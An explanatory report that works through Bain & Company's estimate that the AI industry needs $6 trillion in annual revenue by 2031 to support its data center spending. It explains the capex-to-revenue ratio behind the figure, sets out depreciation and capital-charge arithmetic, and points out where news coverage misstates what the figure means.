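# The estimate that AI needs $6 trillion in annual revenue to pay for its data centers

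## What the $6 trillion figure means and the terms needed to read it

In September 2026 the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 to support its spending on data centers. A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI companies use data centers to train their models, which means building them from huge amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for customers. Bain puts the cost of one large new site, Meta's Prometheus, at about $24 billion (Kobie, 2026, *Here's how AI could pay for itself*). Companies are building these sites before most of the customers exist, and Bain's analysts describe the construction as running "ahead of the demand curve". This raises the question of how much those customers would eventually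 have to spend.

Bain published the $6 trillion estimate on September 29, 2026, in Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026), a chapter in the seventh edition of its yearly Global Technology Report. Several news outlets reported the figure the same day. On October 2, the trade publication Network World ran a short item, Cooter's *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (2026), which credits Bain and adds no separate calculation. The news reports therefore all repeat one firm's estimate.

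The estimate has also grown quickly. In September 2025, Bain's press release for the previous edition, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030. The target year has since moved by one year, and the requirement has tripled. Bain based the earlier figure on about $500 billion of investment a year and the new one on $1.5 trillion, assuming both times that spending is about 25% of revenue. The whole increase therefore comes from the amount of building Bain expects, and is not evidence that AI has become a worse business.

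The $6 trillion is a *required revenue*, meaning the revenue that would justify a given investment under stated assumptions. Similarly, a landlord can work out the rent needed to cover the cost of a house without predicting that any tenant will pay it. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* makes this distinction explicitly. Bain's other numbers support it, since the firm thinks existing AI products could bring in at most $1.8 trillion a year by 2031.

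The $6 trillion is a single year's sales, not a debt, although "pay off" in Cooter's headline may suggest one. AI companies do borrow to build, but nobody owes $6 trillion under this estimate, and taking in that amount once would not be enough. Other wording makes the figure look like a construction cost. The page title of Udinmwen (2026), *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, states that data center buildouts "require $6 trillion by 2031", and Quinn uses the phrase "$6 Trillion Buildout". Bain's projection for construction spending in 2031 is $1.5 trillion.

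Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on information technology will be just under $6.4 trillion in 2026. That includes devices, software, services and almost everything else. Annual revenue from AI alone would have to reach nearly that amount five years later.

### Who builds, who rents and who sells

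AI revenue is hard to count because several companies usually stand between a data center and a chatbot user. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) sorts these companies into groups that often overlap. Hardware vendors such as Nvidia design and sell the chips and servers. Cloud providers own data centers and rent out computing capacity, often at a price per chip per hour. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them, either by monthly subscription or by the amount of text a customer's software sends and receives.

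The largest builders of data centers are called *hyperscalers*. Carpinelli and colleagues use the word mainly for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 65% of the world's cloud market. Here it means the five companies whose spending Bain adds up: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Meta differs from the other four in using its data centers mostly for its own apps, and it earns its money from advertising. A *neocloud* is a smaller company, such as CoreWeave, that specializes in renting out AI computing capacity.

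Property developers and infrastructure funds often put up the buildings and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts, as Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes in *Financing the AI Buildout*. Lenders like the arrangement because the hyperscalers have strong credit ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support financing on this scale alone, so they get their computing through agreements with hyperscalers. In Van Nieuwerburgh's account, these agreements in effect let them rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness as well as use their machines.

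When the revenues of every company in the chain are added together, the total depends on where the boundaries between companies fall. In an invented example, a customer pays an AI lab $20 for a month's subscription. The lab pays $12 of that to a hyperscaler for computing, and the hyperscaler pays $2 to the developer that owns the building. The lab reports $20 of revenue, the hyperscaler $12 and the developer $2, which adds up to $34 of "AI revenue" from a customer who spent $20. If the customer had subscribed to Google's chatbot instead, and Google had run it in its own data center, the $20 would have been counted only once.

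Nvidia's chip sales to hyperscalers don't count toward the $6 trillion. Nvidia books the sales as revenue, but for the hyperscalers the purchases are part of the investment that AI revenue is supposed to cover.

Bain's figure is best read as money that comes in from outside the chain, counted once. This fits the sources Bain has in mind for existing products, which are consumer subscriptions, advertising and business spending on AI tools. Progress toward the figure is hard to check because, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, hyperscalers do not separate AI from ordinary cloud services in their accounts, and some of the leading labs are private companies that do not publish theirs.

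Because of double counting, comparisons with whole countries also need some care. Jassem (2026), in *Just how big is $6 trillion?*, correctly observes that the required revenue is larger than the economy of every country except the United States and China. But revenue is the full sale price, while a country's gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value that each business adds, after subtracting what it bought from other businesses. If a law firm buys the $20 subscription, the lab has $20 of revenue, but in GDP the subscription is one of the costs of producing legal services. Part of the $6 trillion would come from business purchases like this, so AI's contribution to world GDP would be smaller than its sales.

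### What a $100 server has to earn

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and expects it to last five years.

The $100 is *capital expenditure*, or *capex*: money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The cash leaves on the first day. Accountants do not record it all as a cost of the first year, though, because the server will be earning money in the later years too. They spread the cost over the server's *useful life*, the number of years for which the company expects it to earn its keep. The yearly slice is *depreciation*. In the simplest method, straight-line depreciation, every slice is the same size:

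$100 ÷ 5 years = $20 a year

If the server brings in $20 a year after running costs, the company has its $100 back at the end of year five and nothing more. No investor would put up money on those terms, since a government bond would have paid interest in the meantime. The *required return* is the yearly profit rate that investors demand on the money they put in. Say that it is 10%. The server now has to repay the $100 and also yield 10% a year on whatever part of the $100 the investors have not yet got back. The level yearly sum that does both is the *capital charge*, and the formula for it is the one that banks use for a fixed-rate mortgage:

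capital charge = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the useful life in years. For the server, the formula gives 100 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5), or about $26.40 a year. The table shows why this amount is correct.

| Year | Capital still to recover | 10% return on it | Capital repaid | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $10.00 | $16.38 | $26.38 |
| 2 | $83.62 | $8.36 | $18.02 | $26.38 |
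| 3 | $65.60 | $6.56 | $19.82 | $26.38 |
| 4 | $45.78 | $4.58 | $21.80 | $26.38 |
| 5 | $23.98 | $2.40 | $23.98 | $26.38 |

The server also needs electricity, cooling, repairs and staff. The *operating cash margin* is the share of revenue left after these running costs and before any charge for capital. At a margin of 50%, half of revenue is left to cover the $26.40 capital charge, so the required revenue is $26.40 ÷ 0.50, or about $53 a year.

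The break-even threshold is lower, at $40 of revenue a year. That covers the server's running costs and its $20 of depreciation, so the investors recover their $100 but earn nothing on it. Between $40 and $53 they make some profit, but less than they asked for. Headline writers have used words that could refer to either threshold. "Pay off" suggests the $40, while "justify", the word in the headline of The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), suggests the $53. Bain's calculation computes neither, because it divides a year's spending by an assumed ratio without working out depreciation or a required return.

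Not everyone who does model those costs uses a level payment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, gives a simplified condition with the same ingredients in a different arrangement:

revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital

Here the required return is the cost of capital. Suppose the server's running costs stay at $26.40 a year, about half of the $53, and its invested capital falls by the $20 of depreciation each year. In year one, the server needs $56.40 in revenue to cover $20 of depreciation, $26.40 of running costs and a $10 return on capital. By year five, only $20 of capital remains, so the return falls to $2 and the required revenue to $48.40. The five-year average is within a dollar of the earlier $53, so the choice of formula matters less than the inputs.

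The useful life is the only one of those numbers that the company has to guess. If nobody wants the server after year three, the accounts still show it at $40, because the company has deducted only $20 a year for three years. The company must then reduce the recorded value to what the server can still earn, perhaps to zero, which is called a *write-down* or *impairment*. The company spent the cash three years earlier, so the write-down uses no cash, but it records that the company doesn't expect to recover part of what it spent.

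Real companies keep buying servers, so a year's spending is a poor guide to that year's costs. A company that buys one $100 server at the start of every year has five in use from the fifth year on. Its capex is still $100 a year, but it needs about $264 a year from customers, five times what it would need for one server.

### Yearly or cumulative, worldwide or American

Published estimates of the AI buildout cover different periods and territories, and people often quote them side by side without saying so. Bain's $6 trillion is the annual revenue required worldwide. Bain also projects a similar amount of spending on data center construction, but that figure is a total over several years. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that the firm's data center model projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of spending on nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030. (A gigawatt, a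 billion watts, measures how much electricity the sites can draw.) The required annual revenue falls within that range by coincidence.

Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is also cumulative, but it covers only the United States. He estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing hardware. Announced and planned American projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032, equivalent to a thousand such campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion.

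Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for one country is higher than Bain's for the whole world because he counts more gigawatts. He covers two more years than Bain and counts capacity that developers have announced or planned, some of which they may never build. Construction costs per gigawatt are similar, working out to $41 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's figures and between $33 billion and $43 billion in Bain's.

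Even figures for the same year can measure different things. Kobie lists three for 2026. Bain expects $780 billion of capex from the five hyperscalers, which includes investment unrelated to AI. The research firm IDC puts spending on AI infrastructure at $497 billion. Gartner's total is over $1 trillion because it includes a wider range of equipment.

News reports often give AI labs' sales as *annualized revenue*, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A lab that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it took in only $6 billion over the past twelve months. A fast-growing company's annualized revenue is well above what it has collected in any year, so it isn't directly comparable to Bain's $6 trillion, which is a full year's sales.

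## How Bain arrives at $6 trillion

Bain gets to $6 trillion with a single division. The firm forecasts that annual spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, and it assumes that capex will run at about 25% of the industry's revenue:

$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.25 = $6 trillion a year

Bain's calculation has no separate inputs for useful life, interest rate or required return, so the 25% ratio must already include any assumptions Bain makes about how long chips last or how much profit investors want. The result is only as reliable as the spending forecast and the ratio, and there is much better evidence for the forecast than for the ratio.

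### The spending forecast

Dina reports that the $1.5 trillion covers new data centers and computing capacity, plus upgrades to the chips, memory and networking equipment in existing sites. The upgrades are a recurring expense because chips need replacing much sooner than buildings. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), gives the usual estimate of an AI chip's life as four to six years, compared with roughly 20 years for a data center building. Even if companies stopped adding sites in 2031, they would still spend heavily on chips every year.

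Spending is already more than halfway to the forecast. Bain expects the five hyperscalers to spend $780 billion in 2026, nearly five times what they spent three years earlier. The same five spent $448 billion in 2025, according to Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time*, so Bain's figure would be a rise of about 74% in one year.

The companies' own spending guidance supports Bain's total. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and got $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, which leaves $40 billion to $60 billion of Bain's total for Oracle. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Another quarter at about that level would bring their spending for the year within the range of the guidance.

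It is hard to tell how much of the $780 billion is unrelated to AI, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. The total also leaves out some AI construction, because a site that a hyperscaler leases appears mostly in the developer's accounts. Meta, for example, has committed to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished facilities starting in 2028 and 2029.

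Getting from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031 takes growth of 14% a year, so Bain is assuming a sharp slowdown. The research group Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the hyperscalers' quarterly capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 and found a rate of 72% a year. At that pace, the five companies would pass $1.5 trillion in 2028. Fitzgerald thinks the four he follows will probably spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027, after which growth of 11% a year would be enough to reach $1.5 trillion in 2031. If the slowdown comes later than Bain expects, the required revenue will be higher than $6 trillion.

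Bain also cites Epoch data showing that the largest AI data centers double in size and cost every 12 to 16 months. According to 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Bain study, the firm says leading sites are now close to 1 gigawatt and projects that many will approach 2 gigawatts in 2027 and that the largest campus could reach 9 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Growing from 1 gigawatt to 9 in a little over four years means doubling about every 16 months, so Bain has used the slow end of the range. The growth of individual sites is weaker support for the $1.5 trillion than the capex figures are, because companies could put the same total spending into fewer, larger campuses.

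The remaining support is Bain's data center model, in which $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of construction would almost triple the world's capacity in five years. That total is roughly consistent with the annual forecast. If spending starts at $780 billion in 2026 and grows by 14% a year, it will total about $5.2 trillion by the end of 2030, near the low end of the range.

Lee and Greenbaum reach similar numbers from the supply side. They start with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center sales and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing hardware. They then add the buildings and power supply those chips would need. Their baseline rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and totals $7.6 trillion over the six years. Without 2031, the total is $6 trillion, which again falls inside Bain's range. S&P Global's (2026) forecasts for three kinds of AI infrastructure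 work (training models, running them and preparing data) add up to about $1.16 trillion in 2030, a little below the roughly $1.3 trillion that Bain's figure would reach that year with steady growth.

Given this agreement, $1.5 trillion is a fair summary of what the industry expects to spend, but the agreement is not evidence that customers will want the capacity. Lee and Greenbaum do not forecast demand for AI, and Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales depend largely on the same hyperscaler plans that Bain uses.

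### Where the 25% comes from

The ratio goes back at least to the previous edition of Bain's report. Crawford, Hoecker and Aulanier (2025), in *Technology Report 2025*, refer to an analysis of "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud service providers" and conclude that $500 billion of annual capex corresponds to $2 trillion of revenue. They do not specify the providers, the years or the individual ratios. In the 2026 edition, according to 金融界, Bain acknowledges that 25% looks ambitious but considers it reasonable given trends among cloud providers.

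The word "sustainable" means that 25% is a judgment about what a healthy cloud business can keep up, not just an average of what such businesses have done. Bain seems to intend the figure to leave room for profit. In Bain's 2025 press release, David Crawford, who chairs the firm's technology practice, describes the $2 trillion as what the industry would need to meet demand "profitably", but he doesn't give a rate of profit.

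A ratio of 25% is high by the standards of the past decade. The investment firm BOND calculated, using data through early 2025, that capex at six large American technology companies had reached 15% of revenue, up from 8% ten years earlier. The comparison is loose because BOND's six include Apple and Nvidia, which spend little on data centers for their size, and exclude Oracle. BOND also counts only the AWS part of Amazon.

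25% is probably low by 2026 standards. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $251 billion in 2024. Their guidance for 2026 is nearly three times that. If capex was 15% of revenue in 2024, as in BOND's group, and revenue has grown by 20% a year since, the ratio would now be about 30%. The hyperscalers' actual ratio may well be higher, since BOND's group includes Apple and Nvidia, which lower its figure.

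The hyperscalers could not sustain the present ratio for long from their own earnings. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, and in the third quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Bain is therefore right not to treat the 2026 ratio as normal, but these figures show only that a sustainable ratio is below today's, and it could be anywhere in a wide range.

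The estimate depends heavily on the ratio chosen from that range. The table applies several ratios to Bain's forecast for 2031 and, for comparison, to the hyperscalers' capex in 2026.

| Capex as a share of revenue | Required revenue at $1.5 trillion of capex | Required revenue at $780 billion of capex |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $10.0 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| 20% | $7.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
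| 25% | $6.0 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 35% | $4.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 50% | $3.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

Bain divides by this ratio, so a mistake in it matters more if the true ratio is lower than if it is higher. A ratio ten percentage points lower would add $4 trillion to the required revenue, while one ten points higher would remove only $1.7 trillion.

The company in the earlier example bought a $100 server every year and needed about $264 of annual revenue, so its ratio of capex to revenue was 38%. At that ratio, $1.5 trillion of capex would require about $4 trillion of revenue. The 38% depends on the assumed five-year useful life, 10% required return and 50% operating cash margin. Bain's 25% must correspond to some combination of values for the same assumptions, but a reader can't tell which one, and so can't say whether new information about chip life or margins should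 raise or lower the $6 trillion.

### Whether a cloud ratio suits AI

One reason to borrow the ratio from cloud computing is that the same companies are building the same kind of facility and renting out much of it in the same way. Their executives also expect revenue to catch up with spending, which would have to happen for the ratio to stabilize. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in October that AWS could have $1 trillion of annual revenue within five to ten years. At its third-quarter rate, AWS's capex is about $204 billion a year, or 20% of that. The actual ratio would be higher, because Amazon plans to spend considerably more in 2027.

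A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear whose revenue the 25% refers to. A cloud provider's revenue is what it charges for computing, while the $6 trillion appears to mean what final customers pay. Often an AI lab buys the computing and sells to those customers, and its prices also have to cover its own staff, research and profits.

In the invented example of the $20 subscription, the hyperscaler received $12. If it spends 25% of that revenue on capex, it spends $3, or 15% of what the customer paid. If that 15% held across the whole industry, $1.5 trillion of capex would require $10 trillion of customer spending. Where a hyperscaler sells its own AI directly, as Google does with its chatbot, the 25% applies to everything the customer pays. So if 25% is the right ratio for a cloud business, final customers would have to spend more than $6 trillion. How much more depends on how much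 of the market goes through separate labs and how much those labs keep.

Relying on the hyperscalers' accounts could instead make Bain's estimate too high. AWS accounted for about two-thirds of Amazon's capex in the third quarter but a much smaller share of its sales, most of which come from retail. Amazon's ratio of capex to sales is therefore much lower for the whole company than for its cloud business. Software sales at Microsoft and advertising sales at Google lower those companies' ratios in a similar way. If Bain took its 25% from whole companies, the ratio for computing alone would be higher and the required revenue would be below $6 trillion. If Bain isolated the cloud businesses first, the estimate doesn't have this problem.

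AI also uses a smaller share of its equipment to serve paying customers than ordinary cloud computing does. Customers outside the industry pay for training only indirectly, through what they pay to use finished models. S&P Global estimates that training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks) accounted for $127 billion of AI infrastructure revenue in 2025, compared with $101 billion for running finished models. It expects running models to overtake training in 2027 and to reach $532 billion by 2030, compared with $336 billion for training. If that is right, AI will be more like an ordinary cloud business by 2031, Bain's target year, than it is now, so applying a cloud ratio is less doubtful for that year than for 2026.

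Timing also affects the ratio of capex to revenue in any growing business. A server installed in December 2031 will earn almost nothing that year, but its full cost is included in 2031 capex. Revenue in 2031 will come mostly from equipment that companies bought earlier, when they were spending less. Dividing capex by a same-year ratio therefore works only if the AI industry grows about as fast as the cloud providers did when Bain measured them.

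### What the ratio implies about depreciation

Growth also affects how much of the spending appears as a cost in the companies' accounts. If the industry spends the same amount every year for longer than the equipment lasts, annual depreciation equals one year's capex. At Bain's ratio of capex to revenue, depreciation would be 25% of revenue.

If spending is growing, depreciation lags behind it, because the accounts are still working through the smaller purchases of earlier years. Take growth of 20% a year, assets that last five years, and accountants who start to depreciate each purchase in the following year. With capex of $1.5 trillion in 2031, the previous five years' capex would add up to about $4.5 trillion. A fifth of that is $0.9 trillion, which is 60% of capex and 15% of revenue. (If the accountants start in the year of purchase, the result is 18% of revenue.)

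Bain's figures imply the slower growth rate of 14% a year. The next table uses that rate, starts from the hyperscalers' $780 billion, and keeps the same accounting rules.

| Year of purchase | Capex | Depreciation charged in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $780 billion | $156 billion |
| 2027 | $889 billion | $178 billion |
| 2028 | $1,013 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $1,155 billion | $231 billion |
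| 2030 | $1,316 billion | $263 billion |
| Total | $5,153 billion | $1,031 billion |

Depreciation of $1.03 trillion is 69% of that year's capex and 17% of the $6 trillion.

The difference between 17% and 25% matters to anyone who judges the industry by its reported profits. If the industry reaches $6 trillion of revenue in 2031 and running costs take 60% of it, $2.4 trillion would be left. After depreciation, the companies would report $1.37 trillion of profit before interest and tax. If capex then stayed at $1.5 trillion and revenue at $6 trillion for the next five years, depreciation would climb to $1.5 trillion and profit would fall by about a third, to $0.9 trillion. The cash left after running costs and capex would be $0.9 trillion throughout.

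The five-year depreciation period is a simplification. About 65% of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which the company generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Longer lives would reduce depreciation in 2031 and spread the later increase over more years.

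### The estimate of 2025

Bain based its earlier figure of $2 trillion in required annual revenue on an estimate by Crawford and colleagues that the world's computing needs could reach 200 gigawatts by 2030, with half of that in the United States.

Bain then asked whether businesses could find that much money in their existing budgets. Moving all of companies' on-premises computing to the cloud would free about $430 billion a year. Using AI to cut sales, marketing and customer support costs by 20% would save about $510 billion, and a similar saving on research and development would add $270 billion. These savings came to about $1.2 trillion, which left a gap of $800 billion. The gap in the 2026 edition is at least $4.2 trillion, but Bain now measures it against the revenue it expects from AI products instead of customers' savings.

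In 2025, Bain forecast that the world would need to spend $500 billion a year on new data centers by 2030. Four companies already spent more than that in the first nine months of 2026, though their total includes capex of all kinds.

Bain has since tripled its spending forecast, mainly because it expects each gigawatt to cost more. The earlier forecast of $500 billion a year comes to $2.5 trillion over five years. If that money was to pay for 200 gigawatts of new capacity, as Bain's press release suggests, each gigawatt would cost $12.5 billion. But the full report describes the 200 gigawatts as a total, which could include existing capacity. The projected 150 new gigawatts would almost triple existing capacity, which must therefore be roughly 75 gigawatts. Subtracting those from the 200 raises the cost to about $20 billion per gigawatt, still well below the $33 billion to $43 billion in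 the 2026 model.

Part of the gap may come from what Bain counted. Lee and Greenbaum assume that a data center costs about $15 billion per gigawatt without chips, so the 2025 figure looks closer to the price of the buildings alone. The 2026 forecast explicitly includes computing equipment and its upgrades. Construction has also become more expensive. Lee and Greenbaum put traditional cloud sites at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt and the next generation of AI sites at $15 billion to $20 billion, again without chips. Much of the additional $4 trillion in required revenue therefore seems to come from a higher cost per gigawatt. A fall in chip prices would reduce the required revenue unless companies responded by buying more chips.

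## Where Bain expects the revenue to come from

Bain expects existing AI products to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. According to Dina, Bain thinks businesses could pay AI providers $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion of that for help with software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT. Consumer subscriptions and advertising would bring in the other $200 billion to $400 billion. The remaining $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion of the $6 trillion would have to come from other sources.

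Some coverage presents the forecast for existing products as money the industry already earns. The page description of Open Magazine's article mentions "today's $1.2–$1.8 trillion in AI revenue", although the article itself correctly describes what these products could generate. Free Press Journal's *AI Industry Needs $6 Trillion Annual Revenue By 2031* states that existing services "may contribute $1.8 trillion", which drops the lower figure and is easy to mistake for current sales. In 2026 these products earn only a small fraction of that amount. The $4.2 trillion gap would remain even after five years of very fast growth.

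If existing products do as well as Bain thinks they can, they will bring in $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2031. At Bain's 25% ratio of capex to revenue, that would support $450 billion of capex a year. The five hyperscalers already spent about that much in 2025, though not all of it on AI.

The forecast for businesses is also ambitious compared with Bain's 2025 report. Even if AI providers could charge for the entire $510 billion a year that Crawford and colleagues expected companies to save on sales, marketing and customer support, they would need another $490 billion to $890 billion from software development and IT to reach the forecast. Either Bain now expects much larger savings, or it expects those two areas to supply half to two-thirds of the total. The second explanation is plausible because programmers adopted AI early. The 2025 report already noted the rapid growth of Cursor, an AI-powered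 code editor.

### The other $4.2 trillion

Bain names four sources for the rest and gives an amount for three of them. The table puts these together with the existing products.

| Source of revenue in 2031 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $0.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Business uses | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace web search | $0.1 trillion | $0.2 trillion or more |
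| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $0.4 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Simulations, digital twins and robots | $0.9 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Total of the above | $2.6 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Left for products that do not yet exist | $3.4 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

The three new markets with estimates total about $1.5 trillion. Unless search advertising far exceeds Bain's range, at least $2.7 trillion a year has to come from products that nobody sells yet. That is 45% of the $6 trillion requirement, and more than the entire $2 trillion requirement in Bain's 2025 estimate.

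Chatbots that replace web search are the closest of these markets to an existing business. Bain's consumer forecast already includes advertising, so it is unclear how much the two items overlap. Much of the money would also come from existing search advertising. If an advertiser moves $1 million from Google's search page to Google's chatbot, AI revenue rises by $1 million, but Google has no more money for data centers. If the advertiser moves it to OpenAI instead, OpenAI gains $1 million and Google loses the same amount.

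The $400 billion for self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation probably depends mostly on the vehicles. Bain & Company's *Nearly half of industrial automation revenue to rely on AI by 2030* (2026) forecasts that AI will add nearly $70 billion to the industrial automation market over five years, which Bain describes as growth of 22%. That would leave about $330 billion for cars, trucks and drones. Bain may instead be counting all automation sales that rely on AI. Growth of 22% implies that the market will grow from about $320 billion to $390 billion in five years, and nearly half of the larger figure is a little under $195 billion. But most of that would be existing equipment sales reclassified as AI revenue.

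Simulations, digital twins and robots are the largest of the new markets. (A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine or factory that engineers use to test changes before making them.) Bain puts this market at $900 billion, assuming that these tools cut research and manufacturing costs by 10%. If the $900 billion is the saving, those costs total $9 trillion a year. Crawford and colleagues valued a 20% saving on research and development at $270 billion, so a 10% saving would be $135 billion, and the other $765 billion would have to come from manufacturing.

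Humanoid robots are unlikely to contribute much of the $900 billion by 2031. Bain & Company's *Humanoid Robots at Work* cites projections of a market worth $38 billion to more than $200 billion in 2035, and Bain expects rapid growth only after 2030. In 2025, Crawford and colleagues found that most humanoid robots ran for about two hours on a charge. They thought a full eight-hour shift without recharging could be ten years away or more. Most of the $900 billion therefore has to come from software and more conventional robots.

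Vehicles and robots are also a poor fit for the 25% ratio, which comes from cloud providers. A robotaxi company that takes $100 in fares has to pay for cars, electricity, cleaning and insurance, and some of its computing happens inside the car. It is unlikely to have $25 left for data centers. If the $400 billion consists of fares and equipment sales, it will support much less data center construction than $400 billion of chatbot subscriptions would.

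Bain's examples of products that do not yet exist include AI-driven drug discovery, mental health support, and new materials for batteries and chips. Open Magazine adds energy generation. Crawford and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that drug discovery and other new businesses might close that year's gap, but they gave no amounts either. It is reasonable not to guess the sales of an unknown product, but this means the $2.7 trillion is only what remains after subtracting everything else from $6 trillion. There is no evidence that new products will earn it.

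The deadline makes drugs a particularly doubtful source of revenue. New drugs usually spend years in clinical trials, so one that earns a lot in 2031 would probably have to be in trials already, or close to it. Most of the revenue would also go to the drug's maker, which has to pay for those trials, rather than to AI companies.

### How much of a saving a supplier can charge for

Several of Bain's figures start from the money that AI could save customers, but a supplier can't usually charge for all of it. Suppose a company pays its staff $100 to answer a batch of customer questions, and an AI system could answer them instead. The company has no financial reason to switch if the AI service also costs $100, but at $60 it saves $40. If a rival supplier then offers the same service for $30, the first supplier has to match that price or lose the customer. Customers won't pay more than the AI saves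 them, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the system.

In 2025, Crawford and colleagues assumed that companies would spend all their savings from AI and from moving to the cloud on new data centers, which still left the $800 billion gap. If companies kept half of the $780 billion that AI was expected to save them, the gap would be about $1.2 trillion.

The $800 billion was therefore the shortfall in a favorable case, but Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) reported that AI companies' revenue was "likely to fall $800 billion short", which makes it sound like a forecast.

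The 2026 edition is more careful about existing products, because it estimates what business customers would pay AI providers. But its $900 billion for simulations and robots still looks like savings for customers rather than revenue for suppliers. If suppliers can charge customers half of those savings, they will earn $450 billion, and the revenue needed from products that do not yet exist will rise from $2.7 trillion to $3.15 trillion. If they can charge only a quarter, the revenue needed will rise to about $3.4 trillion.

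Another Bain study, *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much of AI's benefit the firm expects suppliers to get. It covers the effects of AI on business profits up to 2035. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that $1.1 trillion of the $4.7 trillion is new profit from productivity gains. If that is a yearly amount, and is what customers have left after paying for their AI, it is close to the $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion that Bain expects businesses to pay AI providers in 2031. Suppliers would then get about half of the total benefit, though this is only approximate because the two figures are for different years. They would need considerable pricing power to keep that much.

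Crawford and colleagues advise software companies to charge for results, such as support tickets resolved, instead of for each user, and they name Intercom and Salesforce as companies already moving that way. Customers can easily compare a price per resolved ticket with the cost of a human employee, so a supplier can ask for a share of the saving. But customers can compare rival suppliers' prices just as easily, so the supplier may not be able to keep that share for long.

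### One more point of world growth

Dina also reports that, according to Bain's David Crawford, funding the buildout would mean adding about 1% to the annual growth rate of world GDP. This has to mean one percentage point, for example growth of 4% a year instead of 3%. Increasing a 3% growth rate by 1% of itself would give 3.03%, which would add only about $0.2 trillion to world output by 2031.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. For AI revenue to rise from almost nothing to $6 trillion in five years, it has to grow by an average of $1.2 trillion a year, or 1% of that output. Compounding gives a similar answer. Without inflation, world output would reach about $139 trillion in 2031 if it grew 3% a year, and about $146 trillion if it grew 4%. The difference is $6.9 trillion, a little more than the required revenue. Bain's claim is therefore about right if every dollar of AI revenue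 adds a dollar to world output.

Some AI revenue will replace other spending, as with search advertising. If only the $4.2 trillion gap had to be additional output, GDP growth would need to be about 0.6 percentage points higher. But customers expect to gain more than they pay. If suppliers get half of the benefit, $6 trillion of revenue would mean $12 trillion of benefit. If all of that appeared in GDP, growth would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points.

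Cost savings also take time to appear in GDP. A company that replaces half of its support staff with AI saves money immediately, but world output rises only when those workers produce something else. Even one extra percentage point of growth would be a large change, since it would raise a 3% growth rate by a third and would have to last five years.

### Reactions to the list

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, thinks Bain's conclusions are more alarming than its tone. He notes that the firm is not hostile to AI or big business, but says its conclusions "aren't that far from the 'this is insane lol' position". He takes the midpoint of Bain's forecast for existing products, which leaves a gap of about $4.5 trillion, and calls Bain's plan for filling it a "crash course in innovation". Udinmwen observes that companies might have to invent businesses that "barely exist today".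 This is fair for the unsized $2.7 trillion but less so for the other $1.5 trillion, since self-driving cars and industrial robots are already in use.

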